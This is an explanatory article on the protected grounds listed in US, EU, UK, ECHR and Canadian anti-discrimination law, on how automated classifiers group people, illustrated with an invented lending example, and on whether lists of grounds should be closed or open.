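# Protected attributes in anti-discrimination law and their use to group people in automated classification

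## How discrimination laws list their grounds and how classifiers form groups

A protected ground is a characteristic, such as race, sex or religion, that a law forbids as a basis for treating people worse. Each anti-discrimination law lists its grounds and applies only in a particular field, such as employment or credit, so it does not ban unfair treatment in general. For example, if an employer rejects every supporter of one football club, a law that names only race, sex and religion gives those applicants no claim unless support for the club correlates with one of those grounds.

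Banks, employers and welfare offices now use software for part of this sorting. *Legal Protection Against Algorithmic Discrimination in Europe* (Xenidis, 2025) describes systems that use correlations in data to score, classify and rank people. The resulting groups need not match any group listed in a statute. But people who test such systems for discrimination mostly compare men with women, or one ethnic group with another, because those are the legally relevant comparisons.

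Lawyers and statisticians use similar words for different things. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the protected ground, a legal category, from the variable that records it in a dataset. That variable is the protected attribute, which the paper calls the "sensitive attribute". It may be missing, guessed, or replaced by a correlated variable. People who share one value of the attribute, such as women, form a protected group.

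### Seven lists of grounds

Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers employment and names five grounds in the US Code: race, color, religion, sex and national origin (govinfo, *Unlawful employment practices*). This is a closed list, meaning that judges may interpret the grounds but may not add to them. The grounds can still be read broadly. The New Jersey Institute of Technology's notice *Title VII* counts pregnancy, sexual orientation and gender identity as parts of "sex". The notice also sets out New Jersey's own Law Against Discrimination, which adds creed, nationality, ancestry and breastfeeding by name. A job applicant in New Jersey can therefore rely on both the federal and the state list.

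Credit has a separate federal statute, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), whose list of grounds has grown. When Congress passed it in 1974, it banned discrimination only by sex or marital status, so a lender who turned away Black applicants in 1975 did not breach it. In 1976 Congress rewrote the Act and added race, color, religion, national origin and age (for anyone with the capacity to sign a contract). It also added two more unusual grounds that nobody is born with, income from a public assistance programme and the good-faith use of rights under the Consumer Credit Protection Act. This history appears in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a rule from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which has primary authority over the Act. ECOA's list is also closed, and it grew because Congress voted to enlarge it.

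In the European Union, most of the working rules are in directives, which each member state must turn into national law. *Non-discrimination law in Europe* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, Baranowska and colleagues, 2024), a primer for non-lawyers, identifies four directives that together cover six grounds: racial or ethnic origin, gender, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. All six grounds apply at work, but only gender and racial or ethnic origin apply to goods and services. The directives therefore do not protect a customer whom a bank rejects for being Muslim or for being 70.

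In 2008, the European Commission proposed extending protection on the other four grounds to areas such as housing, education and healthcare. Adoption requires unanimity, and three delegations still had general reservations after more than 17 years of talks, according to the Council of the European Union's progress report *Proposal for a Council Directive on implementing the principle of equal treatment* (2025). Governments may go further in national law, and many have. French law prohibits discrimination based on economic vulnerability or the use of a language other than French, as Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues note, and Austrian law prohibits it based on social standing or a relative's disability.

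The UK's *Equality Act 2010* covers nine protected characteristics across work, services, premises, education and associations, though not every section applies to all nine. The section on indirect discrimination, for example, omits pregnancy and maternity. The Act also sets rules for defining groups by these characteristics. An age group may be a single year of age or any range of years. People share the characteristic of disability only if they have the same disability, and a racial group may contain several smaller racial groups. Claimants and auditors therefore have some freedom in how they define the groups they compare. A further section covers worse treatment because of two characteristics combined, which would help intersectional groups such as Black women, but ministers had not brought it into force as of April 2026.

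Europe's two human-rights texts use open lists, in which the named grounds are examples and courts may add others. Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids discrimination "on any ground such as" those it names and ends with the words "or other status". The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025), which the court's registry prepared, places age, disability, sexual orientation, gender identity and immigration status under "other status". It also has a heading for situations that fall outside that term, so the list has limits. Article 14 protects people only in the enjoyment of the Convention's own rights, such as respect for private and family life, but a separate protocol extends the ban to any right set forth by law.

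Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also introduces its list of grounds with "such as". It binds the EU's institutions, and member states when they implement EU law. The Charter, adopted in 2000, lists age, disability, sexual orientation and genetic features, none of which are listed in the Convention, in force since 1953.

Section 15 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, which applies to government action, has a semi-closed list of grounds. Judges may add grounds, but only ones that resemble those already named. According to Department of Justice Canada's *Section 15*, a ground is "analogous" if people cannot change the characteristic, or can change it only with unacceptable harm to their identity. Courts have accepted non-citizenship, marital status and sexual orientation. The Supreme Court has rejected province of residence, occupational status and a claimed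 "substance orientation" towards marijuana, and lower courts have generally rejected poverty.

A recent Canadian case partly concerned this test. Ms. Kanyinda, a refugee claimant with three young children, sought subsidised childcare in Quebec, and the province refused because its rules excluded refugee claimants. She argued discrimination by sex, by citizenship and by immigration status, which already counts under Article 14 but would have been a new analogous ground in Canada. According to York University's *Beyond Neutrality* (2026), the trial judge rejected the new ground because immigration status lacked the immutability usual for such grounds. The majority in the Supreme Court of Canada's final ruling, *Quebec (Attorney General) v. Kanyinda* (2026), instead found discrimination by sex, according to the ruling's summary. The rule treated all refugee claimants alike but disadvantaged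 women more, because they more often have the main care of children. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association, which had intervened to support the new ground, regretted in *Supreme Court Affirms Substantive and Intersectional Equality in Kanyinda Decision* that the majority had not engaged with it more deeply.

| Law | Where it applies | Grounds named | Type of list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title VII (US) | Employment | Race, color, national origin, religion, sex | Closed |
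| ECOA (US), since 1976 | Credit | Race, color, national origin, religion, sex, marital status, age, public-assistance income, use of consumer-credit rights | Closed |
| EU equality directives | Employment for all six; goods and services for gender and racial or ethnic origin only | Racial or ethnic origin, gender, sexual orientation, religion or belief, age, disability | Closed |
| EU Charter, Article 21 | EU institutions; member states implementing EU law | Race, colour, ethnic or social origin, sex, sexual orientation, religion or belief, political or other opinion, age, disability, genetic features, language, national minority, property, birth; nationality in a separate paragraph | Open |
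| European Convention, Article 14 | Enjoyment of the Convention's rights | Race, colour, national or social origin, sex, religion, political or other opinion, language, national minority, property, birth, "other status" | Open |
| *Equality Act 2010* (UK) | Work, services, premises, education, associations | Race, sex, sexual orientation, gender reassignment, religion or belief, age, disability, marriage and civil partnership, pregnancy and maternity | Closed |
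| Canadian Charter, section 15 | Government action | Race, colour, national or ethnic origin, sex, religion, age, mental or physical disability | Semi-closed |

Lawyers disagree about whether the flexibility of an open list is worth the uncertainty it brings.

### Direct and indirect discrimination

Direct discrimination is treating someone worse because of a protected ground. For example, a company discriminates directly if it announces that it will not recruit people of a certain ethnicity. The nearest US term is disparate treatment.

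Indirect discrimination occurs when a seemingly neutral rule that applies to everyone puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, and whoever applies the rule cannot adequately justify it. Intention does not matter. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues stress that a firm is responsible even if it did not know its software disadvantaged an ethnic group. The nearest US doctrine is disparate impact, though the two are not identical.

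The distinction between direct and indirect discrimination matters because the available defences differ. Grazioso and colleagues explain that EU law allows direct discrimination only under exceptions that legislation expressly provides, whereas indirect discrimination can be justified if the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. British law is similar, with the major exception that even direct discrimination based on age is lawful if it is a proportionate way of reaching a legitimate aim. The European Court of Human Rights applies a looser test, asking whether a difference in treatment has an objective and reasonable justification. This test is easier to accept when the list of protected grounds is open-ended.

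A 2014 Dutch case, retold by Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues, shows how indirect discrimination is assessed. Dazure, an insurer, sold life insurance online and set the premium partly by postcode, because people in poorer areas die earlier on average. The Dutch equality authority first ruled out direct discrimination, since the insurer never asked about ethnicity. It then found that a neutral practice, asking everyone for a postcode, disadvantaged non-white customers, who paid more on average because low income correlates with an immigrant background in the Netherlands. The authority accepted the practice as justified because cheap insurance with little paperwork was a legitimate aim, two outside experts confirmed that income predicts life expectancy, and it saw no equally practical alternative. Poorer customers could not claim discrimination based on income itself, because Dutch equal-treatment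 law does not list income as a protected ground.

Claimants often find discrimination hard to prove, and EU law makes it easier. If they show facts, including statistics, from which a court may presume discrimination, the other side must then prove that it did not discriminate. Since January 2024, British law has also let people outside the disadvantaged group sue if the same rule puts them at substantively the same disadvantage. For example, a white resident could try to sue a lender that marks down their postcode.

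In the US, whether disparate impact claims are allowed depends on the statute. The Supreme Court accepted them under Title VII in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971) and under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, and a plurality of the justices accepted them for age discrimination in employment in 2005. The Court has never decided the question for ECOA. From 1977, the regulation implementing ECOA referred to an "effects test", based on congressional reports that cited *Griggs*, and its official commentary said that neutral factors in a credit score could be challenged. The CFPB, which now reads ECOA as banning only disparate treatment, reversed this position in a rule scheduled for publication on 22 April 2026, to take effect 90 days later. The agency argues that ECOA lacks the effects-based wording that the Court had found in other statutes. But the 1976 Senate report left courts and agencies free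 to consider the effects of a creditor's practices.

### How a classifier reaches a decision

A classifier is a rule that assigns people to classes or gives them scores. Programmers can write one by hand, but many now come from machine learning. For example, a lender might use one to predict which applicants will fail to repay.

The lender begins with records of past loans. For each borrower it has features, the facts that the classifier may use: say, debt as a share of yearly income, and months in the current job. It also has a training label, the answer that the classifier should learn to predict, here whether the borrower defaulted within two years. Researchers call this supervised learning, because someone has to show the algorithm what to predict. The algorithm then searches for weights on the features that make its predictions fit the old labels as closely as possible. Suppose it settles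 on

z = −2 + 1.5 × (debt ÷ yearly income) − 0.02 × (months in job)

and turns z into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)). The lender reads the score as the chance of default. An applicant who owes 40% of a year's income and has been in the job for ten months gets z = −1.6 and a score of about 17%. With the same debts and 60 months in the job, z is −2.6 and the score about 7%.

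A score leads to a decision only once someone sets a threshold. If the lender refuses everyone above 12%, the applicant with ten months in the job does not get a loan. If the lender raises the threshold to 20%, the same applicant gets one with the same score.

People make choices at every step of building a classifier, and Xenidis lists the target, the predictors and the thresholds among those that can introduce bias. A lender that counts one late payment as failure will train a different classifier from one that counts only default. The lender's records are also skewed, because they contain repayment histories only for people it chose to lend to.

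### Three places where a group can appear

Suppose this lender adds sex as an input, coded 1 for men and 0 for women, and the algorithm gives it a weight of 0.5 while the other weights stay the same. A woman and a man each owe 40% of a year's income and have each spent 40 months in their job. Her score is about 10% and his is about 15%, so she gets the loan and he does not, solely because of their sex. This is direct discrimination in its plainest form. The man is protected because a law that lists sex as a ground covers both sexes. The rules for age are different, since a British lender could try to justify using it as an input, and the EU directives do not cover age in lending.

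The lender might instead delete the column and use sex only as a category for testing the results. It takes 2,000 past borrowers with known outcomes, half of them women. In each half, 900 people repaid and 100 defaulted. The lender runs the classifier on their old applications and counts the results for each sex.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, out of 1,000 | 650 | 785 |
| Approved, out of the 900 who repaid | 630 | 765 |
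| Share of those approved who repaid | 96.9% | 97.5% |

The classifier has no input labelled "sex", yet it approves a smaller share of women than men, perhaps because more of the women had taken time out to raise children and so had fewer months in their current job. How bad this result looks depends on the criterion, and Grazioso and colleagues describe three standard ones. Independence requires equal approval rates, which the classifier does not achieve. Separation requires equal approval rates among people with the same true outcome. The classifier fails this too, since it would have refused 30% of the women who repaid and 15% of the men who did. Sufficiency requires people who receive the same decision to repay at the same rate in each group. The classifier comes close to this for approvals, because approved women and approved men repaid at almost the same rate.

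In a well-known dispute of this kind, journalists at ProPublica found that COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, had classed Black defendants who did not reoffend as higher risk at nearly twice the rate of white defendants who did not reoffend. The developer answered that its scores predicted equally well for both groups. Both could be right, because when groups differ in how often the outcome occurs, a classifier with equal error rates will generally have unequal predictive value, and someone has to choose which to equalise. The invented lender cannot use this defence, because its men and women repaid equally often.

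None of these gaps is discrimination in itself. Grazioso and colleagues treat a statistical disparity as possible evidence, and a court must still consider whether there is a disadvantage and whether it is justified. In Britain, the lender's figures could give rise to an indirect discrimination claim, and the lender would then have to defend its use of months in the job. Under ECOA, as the CFPB now reads it, the same figures create no liability on their own. If the gap were between Muslims and Christians, the EU directives would not cover it, because they list religion only for employment.

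Testers also have to decide how finely to divide people. A classifier can pass a test by sex and another by race and still fail badly for Black women. But testing every combination soon leaves too few people in each group. Two sexes, five ethnic categories and six age bands make 60 groups, which average about 33 borrowers each in this lender's file.

The system can also create groups itself. Unsupervised methods look for structure in data without labels. For example, the lender could use one to cluster similar applicants from its website records, which show the phone model, the hour of the application and the time spent on each page. Suppose cluster 14 holds 340 people who mostly apply after midnight, on old phones, and fill in the form fast. Among similar past borrowers, 18% defaulted, so the lender refuses the whole cluster. Its members have never met, have no name for themselves and do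 not know they have been grouped.

If most of cluster 14 were women, membership would work as a proxy, a variable that carries information about a protected attribute, and the women in it could try a claim of indirect discrimination. But the cluster may have the same mix of sexes, ethnic groups and ages as the other applicants. It is then an algorithmic group, a set of people whom a system treats alike and whom no listed ground describes. Comparing outcomes for women and men would not reveal that the lender treats the cluster differently. A closed list of grounds does not cover people who apply after midnight, though a lawyer could argue for adding them to an open one. That argument looks less promising under the Canadian test, because applicants can choose when to apply, and judges who rejected province of residence and occupation as grounds seem unlikely to accept owning an old phone.

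## Whether the list of grounds should be closed or open

Supporters of closed lists think a legislature should choose the few grounds that have done the most harm and enforce them strictly. They accept that some people will have no claim, such as applicants whom a lender refuses for applying after midnight. Supporters of open lists answer that nobody can foresee every ground that will deserve protection, so judges need the power to add some. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2022) compares the options for automated decisions.

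### The case for a closed list

A ban on discrimination limits an employer's or a shop's freedom to choose whom to deal with. How much to limit that freedom, and for whose sake, is a political question, and a closed list leaves it to legislators, whom voters can remove. A closed list also gives each named ground symbolic weight. When a parliament adds sexual orientation to a statute after a public fight, gay people gain both a right to sue and an open rejection of the prejudice against them. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius think a court judgment has less symbolic value, even if it leads to the same protection.

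Closed lists also make the law easier to predict, which matters most to private firms. Citizens can expect a government to give reasons for whatever it does, but a shop does not normally have to explain its prices. With a closed list, the shop's owner can find out in advance which few reasons are forbidden. Claimants benefit too, since a woman rejected by an employer does not first have to persuade a judge that sex is a ground. A company building a classifier can test the results by sex and ethnicity before launch, but it cannot test for a ground that a judge will add three years later.

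A short list also allows strict rules. The EU's Racial Equality Directive permits direct discrimination by race or ethnic origin only when the characteristic is a genuine requirement of the job or when a measure makes up for past disadvantage. A shopkeeper who turns away Roma customers cannot defend the policy by showing that thefts fell. No legislature could ban every distinction between people so strictly, because some are necessary. Tax offices, for example, have to treat people differently by income.

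Critics reply that closed lists go out of date. The EU's governments have failed for more than 17 years to agree on wider protection for religion, disability, age and sexual orientation. National constitutions also change slowly. Custers (2023) notes in *Reconsidering discrimination grounds in the data economy* that sexual orientation was added to Portugal's in 2004, Sweden's in 2011 and the Netherlands' only in 2023. But courts are not quick either, because they can rule only on the disputes that people bring to them. Some legislatures do act quickly. Congress added race to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act two years after passing it. The EU's delay comes largely from its unanimity rule, which is a defect separate from the closed list.

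Strict rules also encourage people to look for ways to avoid them. Dutch blood banks used to exclude sexually active gay men because of the risk of HIV, and Dutch equality law had no public-health exception for direct discrimination. The Dutch Equal Treatment Commission held that the banks were distinguishing by sexual behaviour, which made the discrimination indirect and therefore open to justification. Employers who do not want Muslim women in headscarves can try something similar by imposing a neutral ban on head coverings. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius conclude that closed systems offer less certainty in practice than in theory. A legislature could have added the missing health exception, but only after someone had noticed the need for it.

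### Sickness and obesity before the EU's court

The European Court of Justice, whose readings of EU law bind national judges, has twice had to decide how to treat people who fall just outside the directives' list of grounds. Eurest, a catering company in Spain, dismissed Ms Chacón Navas in May 2004, while she was on certified sick leave that had begun in October 2003, according to the Court's *The Court rules for the first time on the concept of 'disability'* (2006).

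The Employment Equality Directive names disability but not sickness. A Spanish judge therefore asked the European Court of Justice how far the ban on disability discrimination extended and, if that ban did not cover sickness, whether EU law banned sickness discrimination as a separate ground, according to the court's judgment. Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions, reports that the judge thought dismissing someone for sickness might be a form of disability discrimination because sickness can lead to irreversible disability.

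The court rejected both arguments. It held that disability means a long-term limitation, arising from a physical, mental or psychological impairment, that hinders someone's working life. A dismissal solely for sickness falls outside that definition. Litigation Letter's *Sickness is not disability* begins its summary with the court's finding that nothing in the EC Treaty prohibited sickness discrimination as such. The court also refused to extend the directive by analogy to a ground it did not list. A worker can therefore still claim if a lasting illness hinders her working life enough, but not for a broken leg that will heal in two months.

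Eight years later the court dealt with obesity. Mr Kaltoft had looked after children in his own home for the Danish municipality of Billund for about 15 years when it dismissed him in 2010. The municipality said the number of children had fallen, but he was the only childminder it dismissed, and he believed that his weight was the reason. According to the case note *Case C-354/13 Kaltoft v Municipality of Billund*, it remained uncertain how far his weight had influenced the decision. The note reduces the Danish court's four questions to whether EU law bans discrimination based on obesity and whether obesity can count as a disability.

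In *Case C-354/13, Fag og Arbejde (FOA) v Kommunernes Landsforening (KL)* (2014), the European Court of Justice held that EU law contains no general principle against obesity discrimination at work. According to the official headnote, obesity is not in itself a disability, but it can become one if it brings a long-term limitation which, together with various barriers, may keep a worker from taking part in working life on equal terms. The mention of barriers was new since Chacón Navas, in which the court had kept close to a medical idea of disability. Between the two cases, the EU joined the UN's disability convention, which European judges now use to interpret the EU's employment equality directive, according to LawEuro's *Handbook on European non-discrimination law* (2019).

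Under this partial cover, an obese worker who struggles with stairs may be able to sue, but one who does the job well and whose manager simply dislikes fat people cannot. When the case went back to Denmark, the court in Kolding ruled against Mr Kaltoft in 2016 because he had not shown that his weight limited him in his work. Critics of closed lists can fairly say that this protects people according to their impairment when the wrong lies in the employer's prejudice. But the example shows only that weight may belong on the list, not that judges should put it there. Michigan's legislature named height and weight in its civil rights law in 1976, and New York City's council did the same in 2023.

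### A new group under an old word

A closed list still leaves judges some discretion, because they have to interpret its terms. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the US Supreme Court decided three dismissal cases together under Title VII, which lists sex but not sexual orientation or gender identity. Clayton County, Georgia, dismissed Gerald Bostock, a child welfare worker, soon after he joined a gay softball league. A New York skydiving company dismissed Donald Zarda days after he mentioned being gay. A Michigan funeral home dismissed Aimee Stephens, who had presented as a man when she was hired, after she told her employer that she planned to live and work as a woman.

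Justice Gorsuch, writing for six of the nine justices, changed one fact in each case to see whether the outcome would change too. If an employer has two employees who are attracted to men and differ only in sex, and it dismisses only the man, it punishes him for something it accepts in the woman, so his sex is part of the reason. The same reasoning applies to Ms Stephens, whose employer dismissed her because it regarded her as a man and would have kept a woman whom it had always regarded as a woman.

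The dissenters answered that hardly anyone in 1964 would have read "sex" this way, and that Congress had for decades considered bills to add sexual orientation without enacting one. In their view, the majority had amended the statute while claiming to interpret it.

*Bostock* gives supporters of closed lists some support, since it suggests that a short list can adapt as society changes. But it also weakens their argument that closed lists make the law more certain. Until 2017, federal appeals courts had consistently rejected claims that Title VII covered sexual orientation, and an employer who relied on those rulings had misjudged the law. The reasoning in *Bostock* also covers only unlisted traits that cannot be described without mentioning a listed one. It would not have helped Mr Kaltoft if Billund would have dismissed an obese woman as readily as an obese man, because changing his sex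 would have changed nothing. Nor does it cover poverty, which can also be described without mentioning a listed trait.

### How the Strasbourg court reads "other status"

Open lists explicitly leave that choice to judges. Gerards (2013), in *The Discrimination Grounds of Article 14*, traces two competing readings of "other status" in Article 14 of the European Convention, both from 1976. In *Engel*, a case Dutch conscripts brought over military punishments, the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg treated the named grounds as examples and found "status" wide enough to include military rank. In *Kjeldsen*, a dispute over sex education in Danish schools, it required a personal characteristic by which people can be told apart. The *Kjeldsen* reading limits the Court's review to differences in treatment based on such a characteristic, while the *Engel* reading allows review of almost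 any difference.

The court tried to join the two formulas in *Carson* (2010). British pensioners who had moved to certain countries had their state pensions frozen, while pensioners in the UK got yearly increases. The judges repeated both formulas and decided that place of residence counted as a personal status. That was not enough for the pensioners to win, because the court thought that people living abroad were not in a comparable position to those in the UK.

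Other rulings by the European Court of Human Rights from around that time are inconsistent. In *Clift*, the court accepted the length of a prison sentence as a status, although it is not innate, in light of all the circumstances and the Convention's purpose of preventing arbitrary detention. In *Springett*, it rejected a claim by pensioners who had emigrated before the UK introduced a winter fuel payment, partly because having earned a right to the payment was neither innate nor a matter of core belief or choice. In *Peterka*, it compared the length and type of an employment contract with the named grounds and found too little resemblance. In *Maggio*, a pension dispute, it considered the justification without addressing the ground. The court's case-law guide, updated in August 2025, lists both accepted and refused grounds from several of the same areas of life.

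| Area | Accepted as "other status" | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Prison | Being a prisoner; length of sentence | Gravity of the offence, in parole rules |
| Work | Military rank; trade-union membership; past work for the KGB | Length and type of employment contract |
| Benefits and residence | Living abroad | Not having acquired a benefit |
| Body and health | HIV infection; height and weight | |
| Money and property | | Having an account with a state bank; holding fishing rights in a particular area |

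The entry on height and weight comes from *Moraru* (2022), in which the authorities had kept a Romanian woman out of the admission process for military medicine. The court treated her size as a genetic feature and therefore a status. Under the EU's closed list, Mr Kaltoft had to prove a disability first. The refusal over bank accounts gives less reason to hope that open lists will cover algorithmic groups, since a person's choice of bank is the kind of detail a classifier might use.

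Gerards thinks the underlying cause of the confusion is that the court has never decided what Article 14 is for. If it bans arbitrary treatment in general, the ground hardly matters and every difference in treatment needs a reason. If it protects people against prejudice and attacks on their dignity, judges should admit only grounds that raise those concerns. She finds both positions defensible but wants the court to pick one. Her complaint is a serious objection to open lists, because national officials and judges cannot easily predict when Article 14 applies, but it does not show that every open list must be this unpredictable.

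### Canada's analogous grounds

Canada's Supreme Court has come closer to a single test. Its first important case on section 15, *Andrews v. Law Society of British Columbia* (1989), concerned a British lawyer with permanent residence whom the province would not admit to practice because he was not a Canadian citizen. Section 15 does not name citizenship, but the court accepted it as an analogous ground and struck the rule down. The judges gave different reasons. Justice Wilson stressed that non-citizens lack political power, so governments can easily overlook their interests. Justice La Forest pointed out that people cannot simply change their citizenship, at least for a time.

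The Supreme Court of Canada settled on immutability as its test for recognising new grounds. In *Egan v. Canada* (1995), it accepted sexual orientation because people can change it, if at all, only through unacceptable personal sacrifice. It did not decide whether sexual orientation has a biological cause. *Corbiere v. Canada* (1999) generalised this reasoning. John Corbiere and other members of a First Nation who lived off its reserve challenged an Indian Act rule that let only members living on the reserve vote in its elections. The majority based its test on what the named grounds have in common. People cannot change their race, and a trait like religion is "constructively immutable" because they can change it only through an unacceptable sacrifice of their identity. The majority treated off-reserve status as constructively immutable too, since moving back would require great sacrifice,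 if it was possible at all.

This explains why residence off a reserve is an analogous ground in Canada but province of residence is not. Moving from Ontario to Alberta does not affect most people's sense of who they are, whereas leaving or staying on a reserve affects a band member's ties to a community and its land.

*Corbiere* also partly addresses the concern about certainty. Once the court has recognised a ground, later claimants do not have to prove it again, so the Canadian list grows through litigation but does not vary from one dispute to the next. The weak point is the word "unacceptable". Almost anyone can leave a religion, and some people do so with relief. When judges say that the state may not expect people to leave, they are making a moral judgment about what people may reasonably hold on to, and "immutability" is a rather misleading name for that judgment.

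### Criteria for adding a ground

Legislatures and judges both need some idea of what counts as a ground. Religion, poverty and obesity are good test cases because nearly every list includes religion, few include poverty, and hardly any include obesity.

Lack of choice is an imperfect test for which grounds the law should protect. People cannot help their race, their age or most disabilities, and it seems unfair to hold these against them. But they cannot help how musical or clever they are either, and music schools and universities select for those traits. Religion is protected even though believers can change faith. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius reply that freedom of conscience is so close to human dignity that nobody should have to give up a belief, while outward practice, such as wearing a headscarf at work, gets weaker protection. That is sensible, but it makes protection a matter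 of degree instead of setting a clear boundary.

Poverty is not constructively immutable under the Canadian version of the test, because becoming richer would not damage anyone's identity. Yet a poor person can hardly escape poverty in order to be treated equally. With obesity, the facts are disputed. Genes explain much of the variation in people's weight and lasting weight loss is hard, but many people still regard fatness as a choice, and that belief contributes to prejudice against fat people.

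A different criterion is relevance, under which the law should forbid reasons that rarely have anything to do with the decision. Religion meets this criterion, since it matters for choosing a priest and for very few other jobs. Whether poverty and obesity meet it depends on who is deciding. A lender has good reason to ask about income, but a state school has none. Weight may matter to a life insurer but seldom to an accounting firm. Relevance is therefore more useful for judging particular decisions than for choosing grounds. It is also less useful when a classifier decides, because training gives weight to whatever predicts the outcome. The invented lender found that sex predicted default, but that did not make it acceptable to charge men more. Defenders of this criterion must mean moral relevance, and then they need some other theory to identify which predictive facts are morally irrelevant.

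Many scholars prefer to ask whether a group has suffered disadvantage and stigma, through exclusion, prejudice or crude stereotypes. This test provides the strongest argument for including poverty. The UN's Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, in its General Comment No. 20 (2009), recognised that poor and homeless people may face pervasive discrimination and stigma, which can deny them equal access to schools and health care. Obese people face open contempt, but not a history of legal exclusion like that of women or Black Americans. Religious minorities clearly meet the test, but a history of disadvantage cannot explain why religion as a ground also protects members of the dominant church.

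Stigma also takes time to be recognised, and a group that formed only last year has no history of it to show. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius list asylum seekers and people with low incomes, little education, unfavourable genes or obesity among the groups still under debate.

The Danish philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen proposes a fourth idea, social salience, in *Born Free and Equal?* (2014). A group is socially salient if people's perception of who belongs to it shapes how they deal with each other across a wide range of social contexts. This explains why laws ignore eye colour. An employer who rejects people with green eyes is foolish, but banks and landlords will not also reject them for it. Religion is salient in some societies and barely noticed in others. Obesity is salient because any stranger can see it. Class is salient too, though a precise income band, such as the second-lowest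 tenth of households, is not. But students, police officers and former prisoners are also salient groups, and few people would want all of them on the list. Salience also cannot cover a cluster of loan applicants whom nobody perceives as a group, a gap that the Oxford scholar Sandra Wachter's theory of "artificial immutability" is meant to fill.

Combining the criteria does not produce a complete list. A rule that required all four would exclude religion, at least if religion counts as a choice, while a rule that required only one would include talent and police work. Real lists also contain grounds that none of the criteria explains. ECOA, for example, protects borrowers who have exercised their consumer rights, because lenders might otherwise punish them for it. Legislators add grounds to stop particular wrongs, and those wrongs are of several kinds.

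### Poverty as a candidate

Poverty is the most important of the missing grounds for automated decisions, though some laws cover it at least in part. Custers compared the constitutions of the EU's member states and found that about half list wealth or social status. Quebec's human rights charter lists "social condition". Under ECOA, an American lender may refuse a customer because her income is low, but not because it comes from public assistance.

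Article 14 names "property" and "social origin". But the two leading property cases that the European Court of Human Rights discusses in its guide concerned French landowners, who were not obviously poor. They did not want hunting associations on their land and complained that larger landowners got better treatment.

An obvious objection to a poverty ground is that every price excludes some people who cannot pay it, and judges who had to review all such exclusions would end up supervising the economy. Landlords should be able to ask whether a tenant can afford the rent, and a poverty ground could allow this while requiring a good reason for going further, for example when a landlord turns away a tenant on benefits who has always paid on time. French law already bans discrimination based on economic vulnerability, so a state can at least write such a ground into its statutes.

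The issue is more pressing now that a shop can use data to adjust its prices to a customer's phone, location and past purchases. Custers observes that all three depend heavily on wealth and social status. A company can thus sort people by wealth without asking what they earn, as Dazure did with postcodes. In research Custers cites, consumers most disliked prices that varied by device, followed by location and then purchase history.

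### Whether more grounds mean weaker protection

Some lawyers fear that a longer list would weaken protection for the grounds already on it. If owners of one type of car can complain about their road tax under the same article as victims of racism, judges may get used to accepting any reasonable justification for unequal treatment, and may then do so in racism cases too. Trivial claims would also take up time that serious ones need.

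Courts with open lists do not treat all grounds alike. Gerards, in *The Right to Equal Treatment and the Prohibition of Discrimination*, explains that for "suspect" grounds the Strasbourg court demands "very weighty reasons" instead of merely reasonable ones. In *Timishev*, the Russian authorities had refused to let an ethnic Chechen enter the republic of Kabardino-Balkaria. The court held that no difference in treatment based solely or decisively on ethnic origin can be justified in a modern democracy. This rule, developed under an open list, is as strict as anything in the EU directives.

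The same court is more lenient about other grounds. It gives states little freedom to treat people differently by sexual orientation or HIV infection, but much more when the ground is age. In *Ferrero Quintana* (2024), it let Spain refuse recruits over 35 for a police force whose officers do physically demanding work. Choice fails as a test for admitting grounds, but the court does treat it as a reason to review them less strictly. In *Bah* (2011), it required weaker reasons for treating people differently by immigration status than by nationality, because migrating involves some choice. In *Hode and Abdi* (2012), it noted that refugees have no such choice.

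This is a good but incomplete answer to the fear that protection against racism must suffer, because judges can relax strict review. In *Andrejeva* (2009), the court ruled against Latvia for leaving a non-citizen's Soviet-era work out of her pension. In *Savickis* (2022), which raised much the same issue, it gave Latvia a wide margin of appreciation and accepted its reasons as weighty enough, given that the country had been unlawfully occupied and annexed. A closed list of exceptions would have left the judges much less room to do that. Somebody also still has to decide which grounds are suspect, using the same disputed criteria, and an employer cannot find the answer by reading Article 14.

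### A mixed system for automated decisions

Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius separate the question of who may add protected grounds from the question of who may add justifications. The EU directives do not let judges add grounds, but they limit justifications to a closed list only for direct discrimination. Direct age discrimination is an exception, since the directives give examples of acceptable reasons for it without limiting employers to them.

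The two authors use "fully open" for a clause that names no grounds, such as Article 20 of the EU Charter, which declares everyone equal before the law. They call Article 14 and Article 21 "semi-closed" because the named grounds guide judges who want to add others. For automated decisions, they recommend a semi-closed list, with example grounds and room for more, together with an open set of justifications.

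One of their examples concerns Dutch car insurers, which charged some customers more because their house number contained a letter, as in 4A or 20C. Under a closed list, a customer has to show that this puts a protected group, such as an ethnic minority, at a disadvantage, and evidence for that is hard to collect. Under the proposed clause, she could challenge the use of the letter directly. The judge would compare it with the named grounds and demand stronger reasons from the insurer the more it resembled them in reflecting bias or crude stereotypes. The customer could also argue that a pattern found among people in flats does not hold for her. After enough such cases, courts might come to treat low income itself as a suspect ground.

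The authors want to leave the possible justifications open because the same techniques are used to set prices, rank job applicants, direct police patrols and diagnose illness, and nobody could write the exceptions for all these uses in advance. Whoever uses the system would instead have to show that it serves a legitimate aim, that it is necessary for that aim, and that the harm to the people affected is proportionate. The authors generally prefer to add a list of example exceptions, but they doubt that anyone could draft a useful one for so many situations.

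Their clause would be a safety net to supplement the existing directives, whose strict rules they value. It would be written into national constitutions or statutes, and people could rely on it against companies as well as the state. Article 14 and Article 21 are too narrow in scope for this. They also argue against a special equality law for AI, and against just adding grounds to closed lists, because a system can always use another variable.

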